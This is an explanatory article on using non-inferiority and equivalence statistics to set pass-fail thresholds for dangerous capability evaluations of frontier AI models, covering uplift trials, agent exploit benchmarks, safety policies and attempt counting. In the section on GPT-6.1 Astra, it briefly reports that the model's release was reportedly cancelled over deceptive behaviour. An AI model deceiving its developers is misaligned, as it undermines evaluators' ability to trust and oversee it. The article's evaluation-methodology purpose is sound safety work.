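# Setting pass-fail thresholds for dangerous capability evaluations with non-inferiority trial methods

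## What capability evaluations decide and what non-inferiority trials test

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests mainly to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. They have to decide on limited data, because a model that solves few tasks may lack the ability, or the test may have been too small or too crude to reveal it.

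Drug statisticians use non-inferiority trials to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated amount, called the margin. Clearing an AI model is a similar problem, and the same kind of trial might be used to show that the model is not more dangerous than a comparator by more than a stated margin.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) covers trials meant to show that a drug works. It explicitly gives no recommendations on using the design to evaluate a drug's safety. A developer who clears an AI model is making a claim about harm, so trials designed to rule out harm are a closer match.

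### Kinds of evaluation

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm." By this definition, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous, and whether it is depends on who is using the model. A novice who wants to make a pathogen lacks knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, while a state programme may already have all three, so the same model adds different things for each.

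The least expensive evaluations are question sets. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists two common ones for biology: LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that might interest someone with malicious aims. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Developers can run these tests quickly, but the Forum warns that they often give only partial insight into a model's capabilities.

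In an agent task, the model receives tools, such as a terminal and a code repository, and works towards a goal without step-by-step direction. ExploitBench, for instance, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100%. OpenAI worried that test material may have leaked into the training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

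Expert probing is less standardised: specialists have the model work on a realistic target and judge the results. In OpenAI's expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host machine. A success like this shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since another team with better prompts might have succeeded.

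An uplift trial compares people given the model with people given only other resources, usually the internet. Uplift is how much better the group with the model does, expressed as a ratio or a difference. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If a fifth of the internet-only group had succeeded (odds of 0.25), 4.7 times those odds would be a success rate of about 54%. Being able to write a protocol also does not mean being able to carry it out. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using mid-2025 models, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure.

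### How safety policies use the results

Most large developers have published a safety policy that names capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, covers twelve developers and finds that most of their policies compare evaluation results with such thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its policy as an if-then commitment, under which stricter safeguards must follow if a model exceeds a given capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

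OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. The Critical threshold concerns new kinds of threat and requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar biological threshold, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

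A few capability thresholds include a number. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. But the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", so somebody has to decide which test scores meet them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

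In practice, a developer may rule a capability out (conclude that it is below the threshold), rule it in (conclude that it is above), or be unable to do either. OpenAI reached two of these outcomes with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It imposed stricter security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, with more evidence, it ruled the capability in.

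Anthropic's results have been inconclusive for longer. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it does not regard those tests as strong evidence that the risk is high. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Automated AI research has become similarly hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

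### Estimates, intervals and errors

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of one kind and completes 10. The 10% is a sample estimate. What the developer wants to know is the true rate, the share the model would complete over an unlimited run of such tasks, and another 100 tasks might easily have given 7 or 13. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent attempts, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth is the standard error:

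√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 4% to 16%. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the test and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula is rough when there are few successes (an exact calculation gives about 5% to 18%), and it assumes that the attempts are independent. The developer learns much less from a hundred near-copies of one task than from a hundred different tasks.

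A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% error in each direction. A developer that wants to rule out a capability is concerned only that the model might be stronger than it looks, so it can use a one-sided test, which puts all the permitted error on that side. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval corresponds to a one-sided test with a 2.5% error rate, the convention FDA uses. Allowing 5% error on that side instead lowers the upper bound in the example from 15.9% to 14.9%.

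A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption the analyst keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and failing to reject a false one is a false negative. Which mistake is dangerous depends on the choice of null hypothesis. The analyst sets the tolerated false positive rate in advance. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a specified alternative is true, and it depends on the sample size and on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis.

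### Superiority and non-inferiority

In a superiority test the starting assumption is that there is no difference, or none in the hoped-for direction. For a test drug *T* and a placebo *P*, with larger values meaning a better response, FDA writes:

- Null hypothesis: *T* − *P* ≤ 0
- Alternative: *T* − *P* > 0

The analyst concludes that the drug works if the whole 95% interval for *T* − *P* lies above zero.

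Sometimes a placebo would be unethical, because an effective treatment exists and withholding it could mean death or lasting injury. The new drug then goes up against that treatment, the active control *C*, and the starting assumption changes:

- Null hypothesis: *C* − *T* ≥ *M* (the new drug is worse by the margin or more)
- Alternative: *C* − *T* < *M*

The new drug passes if the upper end of the interval for *C* − *T* is below *M*. The largest margin FDA considers is the control's entire effect over placebo, which statisticians estimate from earlier trials. A drug that passes therefore has some effect, provided the control worked as expected in the trial, but a "non-inferior" drug may still be much less effective than the control.

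The version for harm is simpler. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), lists "non-inferior safety" as a separate aim, which means showing that a treatment does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. Here *h*ₜ is that risk with the treatment and *h*₀ is the risk in the comparison group.

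- Null hypothesis: *h*ₜ − *h*₀ ≥ *M*
- Alternative: *h*ₜ − *h*₀ < *M*

This fits AI evaluation better in two ways. The comparison group may receive a placebo or nothing, which corresponds exactly to the group without the model in an uplift trial. The margin is also an amount of extra harm that somebody has decided to tolerate, whereas in an effectiveness trial it is a portion of a benefit that earlier trials measured.

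On the line below, extra harm increases to the right and the margin is at 2. The brackets mark three possible 95% intervals, and the stars mark the estimates.

```
   -3      -2      -1       0       1       2       3
    +-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+-------+
A                   [-------*-------]       |
B                           | [-----*-----] |
C       [-------------------*---------------|---]
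                      no difference      margin
```

Interval B lies entirely above zero, so a superiority test detects extra harm. It also lies entirely below the margin, so the treatment passes the non-inferiority test. Both conclusions are correct because the harm is real but smaller than the tolerated amount. The FDA gives a similar example, in which a drug is demonstrably worse than the control and still meets the standard.

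Interval C gives the opposite results. It includes zero, so a superiority test finds no significant harm, but it extends past the margin, so the treatment fails the non-inferiority test. Someone who ran only the superiority test would report "no significant difference" for both A and C, although only A rules out an unacceptable harm. To conclude that the harm is unacceptable, an analyst would need an interval entirely to the right of 2.

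### Three forms of the test for an AI model

Developers compare a model with a fixed score, with people working unaided, or with an earlier model. In each case, the null hypothesis below is that the model is dangerous.

| Comparison | Null hypothesis (dangerous) | Alternative (below the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's success rate *p* against a fixed ceiling *c* | *p* ≥ *c* | *p* < *c* |
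| People with the model (*p*₁) against people without it (*p*₀) | *p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ *M* | *p*₁ − *p*₀ < *M* |
| A new model (*p*ₙ) against an earlier one (*p*ₑ) | *p*ₙ − *p*ₑ ≥ *M* | *p*ₙ − *p*ₑ < *M* |

When the null hypothesis is that the model has the dangerous capability, a false positive is a false clearance, meaning the developer rules out a capability the model has. A false alarm is a failure to reject the null hypothesis for a model that is below the threshold, and a test with more power produces fewer false alarms. OpenAI's August decision on Astra had this structure, though the company published no margin or error rate. OpenAI applied the stricter controls because the evidence had not ruled the capability out.

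The fixed ceiling suits what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, a test for a specific skill whose absence experts believe would stop an attacker. With a ceiling of 20%, 100 independent attempts and a tolerated false clearance rate of 2.5%, an exact calculation lets the developer clear the model if it succeeds 11 times or fewer. A model whose true rate is 20% would do that about 1.3% of the time. (Allowing 12 successes would raise the figure to just over 2.5%.) A model whose true rate is 10% would pass about 70% of the time, which is the test's power against that alternative. At a true rate of 15%, still below the ceiling, a model would pass only about one time in six. With 20 attempts, a model would have to fail every one to be cleared, and the 10% model would do so about 12% of the time. These calculations take the ceiling as given and cannot establish whether a model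 at 19% leaves the bottleneck in place.

For people with and without the model, the natural counterpart is the Forum's threat simulation, in which novices attempt a substantial part of a simulated attack. Suppose 20% of those with the model succeed and 12% of those without it, and the margin is 15 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 22 points. As with interval C, the uplift is not significant, but the model does not pass because the interval extends above the margin. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval runs from about 5 to 11 points. The uplift is now statistically significant, but the model passes because the whole interval is below the margin. A developer can also state the margin as a ratio, with the null hypothesis *p*₁/*p*₀ ≥ *R*. CSIS describes the laboratory trial as finding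 no significant effect, so by that description it tested the assumption of no uplift. The trial could clear a model only if the upper end of its interval were below a margin fixed before anyone saw the data.

The Forum calls a comparison between a new model and an earlier one a relative capability assessment, and it accepts two arguments from such a comparison. The first is that the new model is less capable in every area than one already judged safe without safeguards. This corresponds to a margin of zero in the table, so the developer has to show that the new model is weaker. The second is that the new model performs about as well as one that particular safeguards have made safe, and will receive the same safeguards. This argument needs a margin above zero. If the earlier model answers 40% of 500 questions correctly and the new one 42%, the interval for the difference runs from about −4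 to 8 points, so the new model passes with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5. Since both models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question, which usually narrows the interval. Even a very narrow interval only measures the new model relative to the earlier one, so if the developer was wrong to clear the earlier model, clearing the new one by this comparison repeats the mistake.

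## Absence of evidence and the burden of proof

When an uplift trial shows no significant difference, a developer may be tempted to report that the model gives no uplift and to clear it. The argument against doing so is short:

1. A non-significant difference is compatible with a large one.
2. The smaller the study, the likelier a non-significant result, even if the true difference is large.
3. So if a policy clears models on "no significant uplift", a weak test gives a dangerous model a better chance of passing than a strong test does.

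*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding veins. The doctors enrolled 100 patients, although they reported a calculation that called for 1,800. They concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. If the difference they considered worthwhile had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. A test at the usual 5% level has about the same chance when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish the two cases.

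Trials too small to detect important differences were common. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials with non-significant results from a leading medical journal. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack (mostly streptokinase). Only five gave a significant result, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most individual trials looked like failures.

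To see how this affects a developer's incentives, suppose 20% of people succeed at a task using only the internet. A dangerous model raises this to 40%, and a harmless model leaves it at 20%. The table gives the approximate chance that a developer clears each model under two rules. The first rule clears a model if the trial finds no significant uplift. The second clears it only if the upper end of the 95% interval for uplift is below a margin of 15 percentage points. Both rules use a one-sided error rate of 2.5%.

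| People per group | Dangerous model, "no significant uplift" | Dangerous model, margin of 15 points | Harmless model, "no significant uplift" | Harmless model, margin of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | under 1% | 97.5% | 26% |
| 50 | 41% | under 1% | 97.5% | 47% |
| 100 | 12% | under 1% | 97.5% | 76% |
| 200 | 1% | under 1% | 97.5% | 96% |

Under the first rule, a dangerous model has a two-in-three chance of passing with 25 people per group and almost no chance with 200. A developer with a harmless model gains nothing from the larger trial. Under the second rule, a dangerous model almost never passes, whatever the sample size, and a developer with a harmless model has a good reason to pay for a larger trial. The first rule therefore encourages small trials even when developers act in good faith, because the smallest trial is both the cheapest and the most likely to produce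 a pass.

### Why safety is harder to prove than hazard

The convention of starting from "no effect" suits the approval of new treatments because a company has to produce evidence that its drug works, and patients are protected if the evidence is weak. When the question is whether a product causes harm, the same convention protects the product instead. Altman and Bland accept the convention for new treatments but question it for public health, and one of their examples is the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) from cows. In March 1996, seven months after their article appeared, the British government announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in people.

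The biostatistician Irwin Bross stated the problem in the title of a 1985 paper, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard*. Part of the difficulty is sample size. To prove a hazard, an analyst has to distinguish the true effect from zero, and a serious hazard may be far from zero. Proving safety requires distinguishing the true effect from the margin. A harmless product has no effect, so the distance is only the size of the margin. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the distance. In the example above, roughly 110 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the dangerous model's 20-point uplift. Showing that the harmless model's uplift is below a 5-point margin, with the same chance of success, would take roughly 1,350 per group.

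Altman and Bland also write that "we can never prove the absence of a relation". With a margin, a developer can still overturn a presumption of danger, because it has to show only that the uplift is smaller than a stated amount.

Environmental regulators already work this way. US factories and sewage works must test whether their wastewater harms aquatic animals. Under the traditional method, the laboratory looks for a significant difference between animals in diluted wastewater and animals in clean water, so an imprecise test makes a pass more likely. *It is time for changes in the analysis of whole effluent toxicity* criticises this method for failing to reward precision, and recommends replacing it with the Test of Significant Toxicity, which is based on non-inferiority. The site then has to overturn the assumption that its wastewater is toxic. In a test of water flea reproduction, for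 example, the laboratory must reject the hypothesis that the two groups differ by more than 25%. The US Environmental Protection Agency argues in a training module that the new method gives sites an incentive to produce high-quality data (EPA, 2024).

*EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity*, a conference paper, objects that presuming every sample toxic increases the risk of false permit violations. The table shows a similar problem in small studies, where a developer with 25 people per group would fail to clear the harmless model about three times in four. But a developer can reduce that risk by running a better trial, whereas the people endangered by a false clearance can do nothing about it. Also, a sewage works that fails the test has violated its permit, while a developer that cannot clear a model has to add safeguards. Those safeguards may be expensive and may obstruct legitimate biologists,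 but having to add them is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Presuming danger still needs a reason, and the European Food Safety Authority gives one in *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*. Its field studies start from the assumption that a pesticide harms bees, because earlier, simpler tests have failed to exclude the risk. The same reasoning fits AI models that already pass the quick biology tests, as most of Anthropic's do. It would be much less persuasive for a small model that fails them.

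### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet together with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked independently through 39 four-hour sessions, without protocols or technical instruction.

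The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome was success at three of them: keeping human cells alive through several generations of culture, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

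This was a superiority trial, and the difference was not significant. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. Far fewer people succeeded than they had assumed, which may also mean that the tasks were too hard to reveal a benefit. They later calculated, from the success rate observed in the internet group, that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. If AI had doubled the odds, a trial like this would have found no significant difference about 64% of the time.

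Their other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059, just short of significance). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The second comparison needs some caution because it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Still, the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored.

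After seeing the results, they fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The interval for the main result also has an upper end of 2.62, but this is a coincidence, because the two intervals come from different calculations.

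Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. The main result supports this conclusion only if a 2.6-fold increase would not count as substantial. They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered, but a reader of only the headline result could easily take it to mean that the models had been cleared.

### Rereading the result with a margin

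A non-inferiority test can use the same data. Suppose a developer will tolerate any increase in novices' success rate below twofold. The upper end of the interval is 2.62, which is above the margin of 2, so the models fail. Allowing a 5% error rate on that side, as Hong and colleagues did in their own test, would lower the upper end to about 2.2, still above the margin. With a margin of 3, the models would pass.

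The conclusion also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. The planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4% have a ratio of 2.15 and a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The trial's nine successes give an interval for the ratio that includes 2.15, so by that measure the trial did not exclude the effect it was designed to find. The interval for the difference, calculated from the same nine successes, excludes the planned effect because it ends at 6.9 points, well below 21.6.

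A margin chosen now would prove little, because anyone who has seen the interval knows which margins the models would pass. Someone could propose a threefold increase or 10 percentage points to clear them, or a twofold increase or 5 points to fail them. The 2.5% error rate holds only if the margin does not depend on the data. An analyst who always sets the margin just above the observed upper end of the interval will clear every model, including dangerous ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for engineering and computer science students, therefore requires researchers to set the margin before seeing the data. It adds that a margin tied to a substantive criterion, such as an energy budget, is easier to defend than a round number.

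The interval is still useful. If a developer's policy had set the threshold at a threefold increase before the trial, for reasons unrelated to the trial, the result would count as evidence for clearing the mid-2025 models on these tasks.

### Three verdicts

Once a margin is set, the capability is ruled out if the whole interval is below it, ruled in if the whole interval is above it, and undecided if the interval contains it. At a twofold margin, the Active Site result is undecided. A significance test has no "undecided" category, and readers tend to treat "not significant" as if it meant "ruled out".

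A policy has to state in advance what happens when a trial is inconclusive. If the developer may proceed as though the capability were ruled out, it again has an incentive to run small trials, which defeats the purpose of the margin. The better default is to apply the safeguards the threshold requires until there is enough evidence to rule the capability out. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August 2026.

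The developer should nevertheless report the verdict as undecided, not ruled in. Other companies and governments may act on the announcement, and they need to know whether anyone has demonstrated the capability. The distinction also affects what the developer does next. If the interval is wide because the trial was small, a larger trial may settle the matter. If the true uplift is close to the margin, even a very large trial may not, and a model exactly at the margin would pass only 2.5% of the time at any sample size. In that case, the developer may reasonably stop testing and keep the safeguards.

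Models near a threshold could stay undecided for years, with safeguards that turn out to have been unnecessary. If a company finds this too burdensome, it can raise the margin or accept a higher false clearance rate, and outsiders can then see how much extra risk it has accepted. Quietly counting undecided results as clearances would hide that risk from them.

### The case against formal testing

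Some researchers think uplift studies should not use this framework at all. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 model, and five had only the internet. They had to insert DNA into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Given two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT and three of the five without it completed the procedure. Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

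With groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from about −31 to 60 percentage points. A policy based on "no significant uplift" would clear o1 on this evidence. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead call the results consistent with uplift and say that measuring it would take more participants.

They object that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal testing, and that success is too difficult to measure. They also expect most such studies to be too small to have much statistical power. They would prefer detailed records of what people do at each stage, including their mistakes and how they use the AI. In their early trials, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Unlike a success rate alone, observations like this can suggest safeguards, such as having models refuse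 to give specific instructions for laboratory equipment.

They are right about the value of such records. Hong and colleagues also learned more from the intermediate steps than from their main outcome. But the differences between people are a weaker objection than they seem, because random assignment prevents them from systematically favouring one group. The remaining variation widens the interval, so a small study is correctly reported as undecided. Researchers who give up formal tests must also still decide how many people to observe. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the AI group about as large as the inverse of an attacker's chance of giving up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, they would include about 100 people, reasoning that researchers would want to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence and the frequency of uplift are different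 quantities, and with 100 people the chance of seeing even one instance of a 1% event is only 63%.

Their case also depends on the claim that uplift studies do not currently inform a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. That was doubtful even when they published in December 2025, because under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the safeguards needed for release already depended on a yes-or-no question, whether a model had reached the High threshold.

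Developers have since made decisions of this kind publicly. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was reportedly cancelled for deceptive behaviour (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*), so the decision did not rest on an uplift trial. It does show that a company can cancel a major release on safety grounds, and a company can only judge that a model narrowly missed a bar if it has some idea of where the bar is. Detailed observation can inform such a decision, but somebody still has to turn the evidence into a yes or a no, and setting a margin and an error rate in advance lets others check how they did it.

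### Equivalence tests for compressed models

AI researchers already use tests of this type for the more routine problem of checking compressed language models. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then claim that it performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh argues that testing for a difference is not the same as certifying that performance has been preserved.

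Singh's remedy is an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. One has to reject the hypothesis that the compressed model is worse by the margin or more, and the other the hypothesis that it is better by the margin or more. Both models answer the same questions, so the test depends on how often they disagree, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model disagreed on nearly 18% of 1,000 mathematics questions, but the disagreements in each direction almost cancelled out, so their scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points.

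If *d* is the share of questions on which the models disagree and *m* is the margin, Singh calculates the number of questions needed as

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d*/*m*².

The constants correspond to a 5% error rate on each side and 80% power, assuming the two models have the same true accuracy. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, compressed models typically disagree with the originals on 14% of questions. A margin of 2 percentage points then requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656.

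However, the formula underestimates the number of questions needed to show equivalence. With 2,164 questions, each of the two tests has 80% power, but a claim of equivalence requires both to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,000 questions. A developer clearing a new model against an earlier one needs to reject only the hypothesis that the new model is better by the margin or more. With the same rate of disagreement and a 5% false clearance rate, 2,164 questions would give that single test 80% power.

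## What quantity the threshold applies to

In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. An attempt succeeded if the program scored at least 80% on a standard measure of accuracy. The median score was 76.2%, but 15 of the 46 attempts (33%) succeeded, which put the model over Anthropic's threshold of a 20% success rate. If Anthropic had compared the median score with the 80% bar instead, the same attempts would have put the model below the threshold.

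Drug statisticians avoid this kind of ambiguity by defining the estimand, the exact quantity a study aims to estimate, before the trial begins. According to FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of an international guideline, the definition covers the treatment and its comparator, the patients, the outcome for each patient, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages. Planners also have to decide how to handle events after treatment starts that change what the outcome means, such as a patient switching to another drug.

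A patient in a drug trial normally has one outcome, so FDA does not list a number of attempts, but an AI model can try the same task thousands of times. A capability threshold therefore has no definite meaning until the developer specifies five things: whose performance it concerns, what help they have, which outcome is measured, how many attempts it covers, and how the results are summarised. OpenAI's High threshold for biology specifies novices and a comparison with the tools of 2021, but leaves the outcome, the number of attempts and the summary method to whoever designs the test.

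*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes such choices explicit. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights studied an unreleased model with the help of 527 participants. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The table compares the study's biology test with an imaginary drug trial.

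| Decision | Blood pressure trial | Biology test by Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose performance | Adults with high blood pressure | People with at least one college biology course but no completed degree in the field |
| With what help | The drug or a placebo | The model, or a search engine without it |
| On what outcome | Blood pressure after 12 weeks | Experts' scores for a written plan |
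| Over how many attempts | One course of treatment | One plan, written in a six-hour session |
| Summarised how | Difference in average blood pressure | Difference in average score, as a share of the scale |

Some participants also came back on a second day to revise their own plans with the model's help. In at least one of the four domains, the model significantly changed scores in opposite directions for plans written from scratch and revised plans. Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the model improved both kinds of plan, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this rule. The rule is sensible for confirming uplift but poor for clearing a model, because even a large benefit to people starting from scratch would not count as material if the model did nothing for those who already had a plan.

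### Whose performance, and with what help

A drug's average effect suits a decision about a population of patients because the benefits add up across them. An average can also be a reasonable summary of misuse risk, because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attackers times their average chance of success. But it has to be the average among people who would attempt an attack, and they may be far more skilled or persistent than study participants.

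An average over ordinary users can also hide a large benefit to a small group. Suppose a model raises one user in twenty from a 10% chance of success to 80% and does nothing for the others. The average rises by 3.5 percentage points, so the model would pass if the margin were 5 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of expertise, which would reveal such a group if its members could be recognised in advance by their expertise. If they differ from other users in patience or skill with chatbots instead, the developer would have to look at the best performers as well as the average.

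Participants do not always stick to the help they are assigned. Suppose people succeed 40% of the time with a model and 20% without it, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the model group ignores the model and a quarter of the internet group secretly uses it, the success rates become 35% and 25%. The measured uplift is then 10 points, and with enough participants the model will pass a test with a 15-point margin that it should have failed.

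This kind of dilution helps the company in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in a superiority trial it obscures the difference the company wants to show. FDA warns that two groups can look more alike once patients stop their assigned treatment or take another, and suggests that planners can choose an estimand that is more sensitive to differences. For an AI developer, that would usually be the uplift if everyone used exactly the help they were assigned. Excluding participants who didn't comply could bias the estimate, since they may differ from those who did. It is better to block chatbots on the internet group's computers and make sure the other group knows how to use the model.

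### One attempt or many

A "creative biology" test in the same system card shows how much a model's average and maximum scores can differ. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, and Anthropic used them as a weak proxy for designing new weapons. Claude Opus 4's mean score was 0.45, close to the 0.41 of the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81.

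Anthropic preferred the mean because the answers are hard to verify, so an attacker would not know which of the 30 was right. The argument is good when the attacker is an isolated amateur with an obscure question. Someone who picks one answer at random will score 0.45 on average, however many answers the model produces.

The argument fails when the attacker can check the answers. An attacker looking for a way into a computer can run each attempted exploit and see whether it works, so for cyberattacks the best of many attempts is often the relevant figure. In biology, a group with a laboratory can try several designs, although each trial costs time and materials. Even someone who can check nothing may beat the mean by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent answers will be right about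 85% of the time. (If it usually gives the same wrong answer, asking again makes matters worse.)

With a chance *q* of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses this formula to criticise safety tests that examine only a model's most likely answer. A 1% chance of a harmful output per attempt becomes about a 15% chance of at least one in 16 attempts.

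The formula also helps interpret the creative biology scores. If every question had been equally hard, with a 45% chance of a correct answer on each attempt, the best-of-30 score would have been almost exactly 1. The actual score was 0.81, which suggests that the model got some questions wrong every time and that more attempts would not have helped much with those. Two models with the same mean can therefore pose different risks when a user can retry, so a developer should publish the success rate for each question or, if the questions are sensitive, at least the distribution of rates.

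Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic did use the more generous count. On two long virology tasks, it treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, reported as "max of 5", and 0.72 on the second, reported as "pass@5", which normally means the chance of at least one success in five attempts. If all parts of the second task were equally hard, a model with only a 22.5% chance of success on each attempt would reach a pass@5 of 0.72. Its score would be above the 50% line with five attempts but far below it with one. Counting the best of five is the more cautious choice for ruling a capability out, but the percentages mean little without the number of attempts.

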